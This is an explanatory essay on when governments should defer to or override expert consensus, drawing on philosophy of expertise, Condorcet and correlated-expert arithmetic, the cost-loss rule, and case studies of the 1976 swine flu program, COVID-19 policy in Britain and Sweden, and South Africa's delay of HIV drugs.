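# Deferring to Expert Consensus or Overriding It: Pandemics, Finance, Nuclear Policy, Technology and AI

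## What it means to defer to experts, and how to tell whether it paid

A government defers to experts when it adopts their answer because it is theirs, without judging the evidence itself. Ministers and regulators do this daily, since few of them can check the trials behind a vaccine, the model behind a bank's capital requirement or the flood study behind a reactor licence. Occasionally a leader overrides the experts by acting against their advice or consensus. Governments have had good and bad results from both deferring and overriding, in epidemics, finance, nuclear policy and the control of new technologies. They now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. The choice is difficult because the field is young, its experts disagree, and many of the best informed work for the companies that governments might regulate.

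Expert consensus is broad agreement among the people with relevant training and evidence on a question, as surveys, reviews or official panels record it. An outsider is anyone else who judges the question, including politicians and experts from other fields. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a specialist in the evolution of viruses, who typically lacks the competence to weigh a lockdown's benefits against its harms.

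The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, requires an expert to have an extensive store of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply it to new questions. He distinguishes this from a reputation for having them, which is mostly what governments see. Alex Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes the resulting dilemma. If experts are people with public standing as experts, they are easy to find but sometimes a mistake to trust. If they are people with a record of being right, they are safe to trust, but finding them takes much of the knowledge one lacks. Worsnip tentatively suggests accepting people with public standing as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable.

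Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski hold that laypeople should set aside their own reading of the evidence entirely, because they overrate it and will do worse by mixing it in. Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves no room to reject plainly absurd testimony. Worsnip finds her objection stronger against deferring to a lone expert than to a near-unanimous field. Where experts are split, Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgment, since they probably can't settle a question that specialists couldn't. A voter can do that, but a health minister cannot, because doing nothing while the experts disagree is itself a policy choice.

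### Questions of fact and questions of value

Hydrologists and engineers are the right people to judge whether a reactor will flood, but they have no special authority on how much flood risk is acceptable or how much a country should pay to lower it, because those are questions of value. Similarly, an economist may know which policy would raise national income most without knowing any better than other people whether income matters more than equality.

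Many policy questions mix factual and moral questions. In *When Should Lay Voters Defer to the Views of Scientists?*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin gives the example of animal research. He argues that scientists know what the experiments yield, but not what it is permissible to do to an animal. He also warns against asking the wrong experts. In a Pew survey, 82 percent of scientists and 59 percent of the public thought population growth would be a major problem. Somin replies that the answer depends largely on economics, and that economists are much more skeptical.

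In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, describes the American fight that year over replacing the Obama health insurance law. Analysts who cared most about poor people losing coverage also predicted large coverage losses and small budget savings, and analysts who cared most about savings predicted the reverse. A big reform can have both big benefits and big costs, yet few experts forecast both. Value judgments also enter the science itself, and an essay in Public Discourse gives the example of a researcher deciding how to weigh false positives against false negatives. A leader therefore learns more from experts' probabilities and the assumptions behind them than from a recommendation alone, which already includes someone's value judgments.

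### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman considered how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when the novice has no time to become an expert. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and similar appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records. He was cautious about all five. Levy accepts that they identify reliable experts, but doubts that a novice can apply them in the disputes where they would matter.

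For most premises in an expert's argument, a novice cannot tell whether they are true or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice can notice when one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, and Goldman treats this as modest evidence that the first knows more. Fluency can be bought through coaching, though, as when lawyers prepare witnesses. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time unless the expert also debates well.

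Credentials are an indirect form of agreement, because established members of a field certify that a newcomer has mastered its methods and accepts its basic findings. They screen out amateurs, but in long-running disputes both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, endorsed the campaign against mainstream climate science. A novice who turns to third parties to rank the experts must then decide which third parties to trust.

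Experts' interests are easier to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap is a good reason to want a second analysis, though it does not prove that the company-funded ones were wrong, since firms may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Comparing experts' interests is less useful when both sides have something to gain, and it fails when a whole field shares a bias. Researchers who depend on the same grants, for example, may all exaggerate their results, leaving no unbiased rival to compare them with.

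Goldman trusts track record most as a test of expertise. He points out that novices can use it without already knowing the right answers, because many questions become easy with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right in advance must know something about the subject. The test works for eclipses and car repairs, and researchers have scored forecasters in some harder fields. It works poorly when the event is rare or when specialists cannot agree on what happened. Levy adds that by the time a record is clear enough for a novice to judge, it has usually settled the experts' dispute.

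Levy concludes that people use these tests mainly to extend trust they already have, since they respect credentials issued by institutions they believe in. This seems right for an isolated citizen, but a government is better placed. It can require experts to disclose who pays them, commission a second study from people with different funders, and make its advisers write down forecasts that it checks later.

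### What the numbers are worth

The remaining test is to count how many experts take each side. The case for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group voting on a yes-or-no question. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. Fifteen independent experts who are each right 60 percent of the time give a correct majority about 79 percent of the time. With 101 such experts, the figure is about 98 percent.

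The case for trusting a majority of experts is weakest in its assumption that their judgments are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, experts who never speak to one another can still err together, because they have seen the same evidence and learned the same methods. When the shared evidence is misleading, adding experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If it lowers each of the fifteen experts' chance of being right to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 21 percent of the time.

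In Bayesian reasoning, the weight of an expert's opinion is the probability that the expert would hold it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would hold it if it were false. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is true, has a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or four, so someone who began at even odds should move to 80 percent confidence. A second, independent expert of the same quality raises the combined ratio to sixteen, which gives 94 percent. Goldman works out the extreme case of dependence, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because the followers would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, even a thousand of them leave the ratio unchanged. A second opinion that is only partly independent still adds weight if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

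Most real experts fall between the guru's followers and Condorcet's voters. Their opinions are correlated judgments: they tend to err together because they share data, training, employers or incentives. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such opinions are worth when the experts give numerical estimates. If n experts have errors with an average correlation r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors, they are worth about

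n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. At r = 0.2, a mild correlation, 100 experts are worth 100 / 20.8, or about five. Adding more barely helps, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/r, which here is exactly five. At r = 0.5 the ceiling is two.

Measured correlations can be far higher. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu list studies with values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. Some of that correlation may come from experts agreeing on the truth, so not every such figure should go straight into the formula. Still, a panel of 100 may provide much less information than its size suggests. Broomell and Budescu also review an analysis by Robin Hogarth, which implies that a new member who lowers the group's average correlation can add more than a better individual judge who thinks like the rest.

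Scientists have to rely on one another's results, and Levy argues that only someone inside a field can tell healthy reliance from herding. Outsiders can still see some signs of healthy reliance. One is agreement that runs against the experts' own leanings. Somin notes that American scientists are on average well to the left of the public, yet far more of them than of the public think genetically modified food is safe and favor nuclear power. Another sign is how the agreement came about. In a mature consensus, independent groups have reached the same conclusion after long testing that could have proved it wrong. A statement with a hundred signatures on a question nobody has yet tested is much weaker evidence, even if the signatories are the same people.

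### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

A leader who fully trusts the experts on the facts can still have good reason to act against their advice. This follows from the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have used in some form since the 1920s. Under that rule, a decision-maker should act on a warning when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

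Suppose twenty hydrologists assess the sea wall protecting a reactor. Eighteen put the chance of a flood overtopping it during the plant's remaining life at 2 percent, call that very unlikely, and advise against spending money to prevent it. Two think the danger is much greater and want a higher wall, which would cost $20 million and prevent a $2 billion loss if such a flood came. The higher wall is worth its cost if the chance of that flood exceeds 1 percent ($20 million divided by $2 billion). A leader can therefore accept the majority's 2 percent estimate, think the two dissenters are probably wrong, and still override the majority's advice by building the higher wall.

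If the wall costs $60 million instead, the threshold rises to 3 percent and the majority's estimate no longer justifies building it. The decision then depends on how much weight the two dissenters deserve. If they put the risk at 32 percent, a plain average of all twenty estimates is 5 percent and the wall is still worth building, unless the dissenters are not credible. To judge whether they are, the leader again needs Goldman's tests.

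Anyone can abuse the rule by imagining a loss large enough to justify almost any measure. But under the rule, only the loss that acting would prevent counts, so the probability threshold for a wall that would hold back half of such floods is twice that for a wall that would hold back all of them. The cost also includes any harm the precaution does, along with its price. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, sets out the rule's limits. The rule requires consequences that can be expressed as numbers, and it assumes a decision maker who cares only about the long-run average. A government facing a loss it could not recover from may reasonably act at a lower probability than the rule gives. How much lower is a value judgment, as is the monetary value it assigns to lives or uninhabitable land.

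### Judging the decision afterwards

Whether or not the leader builds the wall, there will probably be no flood. Refusing to build will then look sensible and building will look like a waste of $20 million, although building was the better decision on the figures above. Walls at fifty such plants would cost $1 billion and prevent, on average, one $2 billion disaster, so about forty-nine of them would never face the flood they were built for.

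People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with how each turned out. Although the students had all the relevant information that the decision maker had had, they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

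A fair judgment of a leader who deferred to experts or overrode them should rest on what was knowable at the time, including warnings already on file and answers the leader could have had by asking, but not on what researchers learned later. It also requires comparing the result with what the alternative would probably have brought, which is often the hardest part. Levy notes that experts still dispute the effect of the 2008 recession on deaths. One study attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to it in the wealthy countries of the OECD, while other work finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot settle how many people died because of an event that did happen, estimates of what an untried policy would have done need wide margins of error.

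A bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad, and a lucky override does not prove that the experts were wrong, but outcomes become informative as they accumulate. If a plant with an estimated 2 percent flood risk floods once, that is bad luck, but ten floods at fifty such plants would mean that the estimate was wrong and that the leaders who relied on it should have asked the hydrologists harder questions.

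## Pandemic advice: swine flu in 1976 and COVID-19 in 2020

When a new virus appears, health officials have to buy vaccines or close schools before anyone knows how far it will spread. If it then fades away, these measures look wasteful. In 1976 President Gerald Ford took his experts' advice to vaccinate the whole US population against swine flu, but the pandemic never came. In 2020 the British and Swedish governments both relied heavily on their official advisers, who recommended different responses to COVID-19.

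### Fort Dix and the show of hands

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, came down with influenza. One of them refused a hospital bed, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick men had the strain already going around that winter. But in February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in samples from four of them, including the dead man. It was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. Searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad found no other case of swine flu passing between people.

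The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Joseph Califano, the next administration's health secretary, asked Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to draw lessons from the episode. They found that the experts were much less sure than Ford believed.

The CDC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, met on March 10, 1976. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave a number in the meeting. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone. They were also short of time, because the companies had just finished the next season's vaccine. Sencer and Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the roosters needed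 to fertilize eggs for growing more vaccine were about to be slaughtered.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked what evidence about the disease would lead them to stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and David Sencer, the CDC director, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the point. His staff had rejected stockpiling the day before, reasoning that a vaccine takes two weeks to protect people while flu strikes within a few days, and that air travel could spread it across the country before vaccination caught up.

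The estimate grew more alarming as it moved up the government. In his memorandum, Sencer replaced odds of 2 to 20 percent with a "strong possibility" and treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision, due within two weeks. After meeting him, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. The department's senior health official, Theodore Cooper, told Ford that the probability was unknown and refused to give a number, though he once offered "one to 99." Cooper and Sencer thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess.

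Ford asked to hear from the scientists in person. On March 24 his staff filled the Cabinet Room with experts, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines and were long-standing enemies. Ford's aides expected Salk to find any flaw in the plan, but both men supported it. Ford called for a show of hands, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, there was a long silence. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to raise doubts privately, but heard none. He announced the program that afternoon with Salk and Sabin beside him.

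The vote was much weaker evidence than it looked because the experts' judgments were correlated. None of them had private data on the virus, and nearly all had learned the same theory, that a major change in the flu virus leads to a pandemic. Several also wanted the program for other reasons. Salk saw a chance to educate the public about flu and justify more research, and others hoped to show the value of preventive medicine. Many thought the meeting was staged and the decision already made, and one told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not having spoken up. Alexander had not been invited. Meanwhile, people inside the CDC were telling CBS News off the record that the evidence did not justify vaccinating the whole country.

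Hearing the private estimates might not have changed Ford's mind. Mathews said later that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 percent. But when Ford asked whether to proceed, he combined a scientific question about the virus with a political one about how much risk to accept. The experts answered both by a show of hands, although the second was Ford's to decide.

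### Forty million injections

The program was delayed because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Congress did not act until August, when a lethal illness among American Legion members in Philadelphia briefly looked like swine flu. It turned out to be a new disease, now called Legionnaires' disease, but the scare had built enough support for the liability bill to pass. When vaccinations began on October 1, nobody had found another outbreak of swine flu anywhere in the world for about eight months.

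Within two weeks of the program's start, three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Nine states suspended their programs. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and deaths at that age are common enough that some will follow any large vaccination campaign by coincidence. Then in November, doctors in Minnesota and Alabama reported patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but occasionally fatal. CDC staff found that vaccinated people were about eleven times as likely as others to develop it. The added risk was small, about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. But there was no swine flu for the vaccine to prevent, so Ford agreed on December 16 to suspend the program. Mass vaccination never resumed.

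By then more than 40 million civilians, about a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine. The government's figures imply that it caused about 380 cases of paralysis and 20 deaths. More recent research has not fully settled the size of the risk. *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022), a review of the field, gives about one additional case of paralysis per 100,000 people vaccinated in 1976, but also cites studies that found a smaller risk or no proven link. Outside Fort Dix, investigators found only one case of swine flu that autumn that they could not trace directly to pigs.

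### Why the verdict on 1976 is still disputed

Neustadt and Fineberg blamed specialists who were overconfident in theories built on meager evidence, and officials who committed to more than they needed to at the time. In their view, buying the eggs in March was urgent but deciding to inject everyone was not, and Ford's advisers should have separated the two decisions. They also wanted the experts to state in advance which findings would change their advice. Because Cooper kept describing the probability of a pandemic as unknown, Ford could not tell in July that it had fallen.

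Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the program at the CDC, replied thirty years later that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. A simple calculation supports them on the March decision. In the spring of 1976, researchers polled 15 scientists and epidemiologists, who put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10 percent and expected any epidemic to resemble those of 1957 and 1968 rather than 1918. Suppose such a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and the vaccine could have saved half of them. A 10 percent chance of saving 25,000 people amounts to 2,500 lives saved on average, and even a 2 percent chance amounts to 500, compared with about 20 deaths from a side effect that nobody at the March meetings had foreseen. If the program saved 500 lives, the $135 million appropriation would come to $270,000 per life.

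Immediate vaccination is harder to compare with making the vaccine and stockpiling it. Stockpiling would have avoided the paralysis cases and kept most of the protection, if clinics could have used the stock in time. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, doubts that they could. The 1957 and 1968 flu pandemics each peaked within six months of discovery, before any country had vaccinated enough people to matter. The 1976 program provides some evidence for his view. Manufacturers had produced over 150 million doses by mid-December, but clinics had injected only about 40 million in ten weeks. Alexander thought people would get vaccinated much faster once the disease was spreading, so that an outbreak in Denver would send people in Seattle to the clinics. That is plausible, since many Americans in 1976 declined a vaccine against a disease that was not spreading. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist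 who had pressed hardest for immediate vaccination, still defended it in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006) as the best use of the science then available.

The World Health Organization (WHO) assessed the same virus in April 1976 and advised watchful waiting, as critics of the program often note. Dehner's archival research makes this look less like superior judgment, because almost no country outside the United States could make enough vaccine for its population, and the experts who met in Geneva knew it. Their drafts became milder with each revision. The editors removed a reference to "man-to-man" spread from the summary of the opening address and emphasized a British experiment on six volunteers, which used a virus probably weakened by repeated growth in eggs. D. A. Henderson, who led the WHO's smallpox campaign and took part in the discussions with manufacturers, wrote in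 1979 that the decision looked wise in retrospect but had been "borne of necessity." In both Washington and Geneva, what officials could do seems to have influenced how dangerous they thought the virus was. However, Walter Dowdle, the CDC's laboratory chief, helped draft the Geneva advice and agreed with it because he thought a spreading virus would have turned up somewhere by April.

Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, also explains that many specialists had expected a pandemic because they believed one arrived every ten or eleven years, citing 1947, 1957 and 1968. But the 1947 strain was an ordinary variant that an early classification scheme had wrongly listed as a new subtype. Without it, the recognized pandemics since 1890 came 28, 39 and 11 years apart, with no regular cycle. Some researchers had begun to doubt the cycle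 at a meeting in Switzerland during the Fort Dix outbreak. An independent scientist could have raised the same doubt in March by asking how many pandemics the theory was based on.

Other evidence came too late for anyone to be blamed for not using it. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, a review of published studies, gives a reproduction number of 1.2 for Fort Dix, meaning that each infected recruit passed the virus to 1.2 others on average. The recruits lived in crowded barracks, and in ordinary life the number may well have been below 1, which is too low to sustain an outbreak.

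Making the vaccine was therefore reasonable, but the case for starting to inject healthy people in October was much weaker. The southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and nobody had given Ford a new estimate. On the figures above, vaccinating everyone would still have saved more lives than the side effect took if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 1 in 1,250. But this calculation assumes the stockpile was useless, and it leaves out the paralysis cases and the damage to public trust in later vaccines.

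Califano took a different approach in February 1977, when he had to decide whether to release vaccine for elderly and chronically ill people facing another strain. He added outsiders to the usual advisers, chose chairmen from outside the influenza specialty and opened the meeting to the press and the public. He accepted the panel's recommendation of a limited release. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended going further and having competent scientists with no stake in the field check the specialists' reasoning, because panels of people who have worked together for years tend toward "group think."

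### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the official experts came from the wrong mix of fields. On March 28, 2020, the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from infected people coughing, sneezing or speaking, which soon fell onto nearby people and surfaces. As a result, early advice focused on washing hands, cleaning surfaces and keeping apart, and less on masks and ventilation (Nogrady, 2024).

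In July 2020, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Australia, and Donald Milton, an American physician who studies airborne infection, published an appeal supported by 239 scientists. They asked health authorities to recognize that people could catch the virus by breathing in small particles that hang in indoor air. The WHO replied that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated places. According to Nogrady, the WHO did not publicly acknowledge the importance of airborne spread until October 2020 or change its official document on transmission until December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, said in 2022 that it should have acted much earlier on the evidence it had.

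The two groups meant different things by "airborne." In hospital infection control, the word described diseases such as measles and tuberculosis, which can infect people across a room or after the patient has left and call for special ventilation and tight-fitting respirators. Specialists treated particles larger than about 5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) as droplets that fall within a meter or two. COVID-19 seemed to fit the droplet category because it spread mostly between people close together and, in early 2020, each patient infected two or three others, compared with a dozen or more for measles in an unvaccinated population. Calling it airborne would also have implied that health workers needed respirators, which were in short supply.

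Aerosol physicists objected that the 5-micrometer boundary had no basis in how particles move. In still air, a small particle falls at a steady speed proportional to the square of its diameter. A 5-micrometer particle takes about 33 minutes to fall 1.5 meters, roughly the distance from a standing adult's mouth to the floor. A 20-micrometer particle takes about two minutes, and indoor air currents can keep it up for longer. Only at around 100 micrometers do particles fall within a few seconds, as droplets were supposed to do. Infection at close range was poor evidence for droplets, because breath, like cigarette smoke, is most concentrated near the person exhaling it, so inhaled particles would also infect the nearest people most.

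Outbreaks were a better test of how the virus spread. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on March 10, 2020, one singer with symptoms appears to have infected 52 of the 60 others in two and a half hours. Droplets that fall within two meters could hardly have reached so many people, but the singers also shared snacks and stacked chairs, so investigators could not rule out every other route. Infection-control specialists wanted stronger proof of airborne spread before changing the rules, such as live virus recovered from room air or trials in which respirators protected staff better than ordinary masks. Physicists thought the droplet theory had never been proven to that standard.

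Lewis (2022) reported in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* that the Oxford health researcher Trish Greenhalgh blamed the delay on the makeup of the WHO's expert group on infection control, whose members relied on their medical training and their field's dominant view of how respiratory diseases spread. They knew which precautions work on a ward and how patients infect staff, while aerosol scientists knew how long exhaled particles float and where the air takes them. Determining how COVID-19 spread required both kinds of expertise, but the WHO had left the decision mainly to the infection-control experts. In 2024 the WHO published new terminology that specialists from several fields had developed together, and it abandoned the 5-micrometer boundary.

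Governments could act before the argument was settled. Opening windows and moving gatherings outdoors cost little, so under the cost-loss rule even a modest chance that the physicists were right would have justified these measures. Japan did something similar. Its advisers studied clusters of early cases and by March 2020 were telling the public to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Giving every nurse a respirator was a harder choice because supplies were short and the benefit was less certain. Nogrady notes that some researchers believe earlier recognition of airborne transmission could have saved lives, though nobody has a firm estimate of how many.

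### British ministers and their scientists

Before the first lockdown, British ministers said repeatedly that they were following the science. In practice this meant following the advice of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), co-chaired by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Britain's plans assumed an influenza pandemic that could be slowed but not stopped. In early March SAGE and ministers were mostly discussing when to introduce measures to flatten the peak, and some feared that acting too soon would cause a larger wave later.

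They also underestimated the epidemic's speed. In mid-March SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every five or six days, but later estimates were closer to three. Over two weeks, infections grow about 7-fold if they double every five days and about 25-fold if they double every three. The government thought it had time to choose when to act, but it had almost none. Ministers advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on March 16 and imposed a mandatory lockdown on March 23.

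Baroness Heather Hallett, the judge who leads the UK's public inquiry, published her findings on these decisions in November 2025. She called the response of the four UK governments "too little, too late," according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She concluded that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. She also criticized ministers for not giving SAGE clear objectives. Scientists can estimate deaths under each policy, but they cannot say which policy is best unless they know whether the aim is to stop the virus or to protect hospitals.

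Her best-known finding, as reported in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, is that a mandatory lockdown on or just after March 16 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, roughly half the total, according to the modeling the inquiry used. Critics attacked the number immediately. The Spectator Australia's *Covid report* (2025) dismissed it on the ground that modeling does not establish anything. That objection would also rule out the claim that the earlier lockdown would have made no difference, since any claim about a lockdown that did not happen needs a model.

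There are better reasons to be cautious about the estimate. It depends on how much of the fall in infections came from the legal order and how much from voluntary changes, and people were already staying home before March 23. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backward from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably started falling before the full lockdown began. If he is right, a lockdown a week earlier would have helped less than the model implies, and what mattered most was how early people changed their behavior. The estimate also only runs to July 1, 2020, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025). Some of the people an earlier lockdown spared would have been exposed to the virus the next winter, still unvaccinated. The estimate also leaves out the harm lockdowns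 did to schooling, work and other medical care.

Wood's result fits another of Hallett's conclusions rather well. Ireland (2025), in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*, quotes her finding that with earlier restrictions the March lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all." That finding has weaker numerical support than the 23,000 figure, but it agrees with the arithmetic of doubling, and a critic of lockdowns could accept it.

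Ministers had evidence against the advice when they received it. By early March, Italian hospitals were overflowing, and some outside scientists were publicly calling for faster action. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told members of Parliament in 2021 that he regretted not overruling early advice that people without symptoms were unlikely to spread the virus. He said he had suspected it was wrong but lacked hard evidence against a long-standing scientific consensus. He didn't need such evidence to ask how sure the scientists were, or what the drawbacks would be of assuming the opposite in care homes until they found out.

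### Sweden's different experts

Sweden's government also deferred to its experts, and so took a different course from most other European governments. Swedish agencies are unusually independent because the constitution bars ministers from directing their decisions in individual cases. The government largely left the strategy to the Public Health Agency, whose state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, doubted that there was good evidence for lockdowns and wanted measures that people could sustain for a long time. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes, and moved older students to remote teaching. It kept schools open for children under 16, left shops and restaurants open with restrictions, and relied mostly on voluntary advice. Twenty-two Swedish researchers published an article in April 2020 calling for tougher measures, but the government kept following the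 agency's advice.

The results look very different depending on which countries and years are compared. By the end of 2020, Sweden's death rate from COVID-19 was about ten times Norway's and about four times Denmark's. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years, is not affected by differences in how countries record causes of death. The WHO estimates that for 2020 and 2021 together, Sweden had around 60 excess deaths per 100,000 people, Norway about zero, Denmark about 30 and Britain 109.

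Including 2022 changes the order. The Swedish writer Johan Norberg, who defends Sweden's strategy, compared European statistics for 2020 to 2022 in a 2023 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He found that deaths in Sweden were 4.4 percent above the average of the preceding three years, less than half the figure for the European Union and slightly lower than in Norway or Denmark. This is partly because deaths in the other Nordic countries rose in 2022, after they had reopened. Those countries still benefited, because many of their oldest people had lived one or two years longer and had been able to get vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. A three-year total doesn't reflect those extra years of life, because it counts a death in April 2020 the same as one in December 2022.

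Such totals also depend on the baseline. Unusually few people died in Sweden in 2019, which makes the following years look worse. An aging population also raises expected deaths each year, so a plain average of past years exaggerates the excess most in the countries that are aging fastest. These choices can reorder countries that are only a percentage point or so apart, such as the Nordic countries, but they cannot explain the gap between Sweden and the worst-hit countries of Europe. Sweden therefore shows that a rich country could avoid a mandatory lockdown without the disaster many foreign experts predicted, but not that its light approach in the spring of 2020 was harmless. Sweden also had advantages that a crowded country could not copy, including many people who live alone and high trust in public agencies.

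The commission the Swedish government appointed to review its response, led by the former judge Mats Melin, also reached a mixed verdict. In December 2020 it found that Sweden had failed to protect elderly people in care, who made up a large share of the dead. In its final report, in February 2022, it judged the reliance on voluntary advice fundamentally correct and noted that Swedes had kept more of their freedom than people elsewhere. But it concluded that Sweden should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, and should have recommended masks in crowded indoor places. It also criticized the government for depending too heavily on a single agency's assessments. Ministers could have sought a second opinion from researchers like the 22 who had publicly criticized the agency, and decided for themselves how much risk to accept while the evidence was incomplete.

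## Leaders who overrode a settled consensus: HIV in South Africa, interest rates in Turkey, vaccines in the United States

The advisers of 1976 and 2020 had only a few weeks of evidence about new viruses, so leaders had good reason to question them. Since 1999, three governments have overridden experts on questions that researchers had studied for decades. South Africa delayed HIV drugs because its president doubted that the virus causes AIDS. Turkey cut interest rates while inflation was rising, and the United States dismissed its vaccine advisers and shortened its list of recommended childhood shots. South Africans and Turks suffered heavily, while most of the effects of the American decisions are still unknown.

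### South Africa's delay of HIV drugs

When Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa in June 1999, laboratories around the world had been testing the claim that HIV causes AIDS for fifteen years, and the consensus was well established. Trials had also shown that antiretroviral drugs worked. In an American trial published in 1987, 19 of 137 patients on a placebo died within months, compared with 1 of 145 who took AZT. In 1994 another trial found that AZT cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25 percent to 8 percent. By the late 1990s doctors in rich countries were combining three drugs, and AIDS deaths there had fallen steeply.

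Mbeki announced in 1999 that AZT was toxic and that the government would not provide it, and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. He had been reading dissenters such as Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who held that HIV was harmless. Mbeki blamed poverty for much of the illness, distrusted the drug companies and compared the treatment of the dissenters to the silencing of opponents under apartheid. Some of his claims had a basis. Poverty does make AIDS worse, AZT has serious side effects, and a European trial had found that taking AZT early and on its own did not prolong life. But none of this was evidence that HIV did not cause AIDS or that the newer drug combinations did not work.

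In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki convened an advisory panel of more than 30 people, about half of them dissenters. Almost no AIDS researchers shared the dissenters' view, so the even split reflected how he had chosen the members. The panel's report gave separate recommendations for each camp and did not resolve the dispute. That July more than 5,000 scientists and physicians signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. The organizers asked scientists who worked for companies not to sign, so the number could not be attributed to drug company employees.

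Mbeki could have made a good decision without settling the dispute. In a Ugandan trial, one dose of the drug nevirapine for the mother and one for the baby cut transmission by 47 percent compared with a short course of AZT, and the manufacturer offered it free for five years. A president who gave the dissenters a 50 percent chance of being right would still have lost little by handing it out. Instead, the government limited nevirapine to a few sites and obstructed a $72 million grant for KwaZulu-Natal. The Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' group, sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the drug available. The health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, meanwhile promoted garlic, lemon juice and beetroot as treatments, and the national treatment program did not begin until 2004.

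*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), by Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of the harm. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients South Africa could have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, 320,000 people died, and the country treated 23 percent of those in need when, in the researchers' judgment, it could have treated 50 percent. The 27-point gap gives 86,400 avoidable deaths. The total for the six years is about 334,000 deaths, or 2.2 million years of life at 6.7 years per patient. A similar calculation for nevirapine gives 35,000 babies born with HIV.

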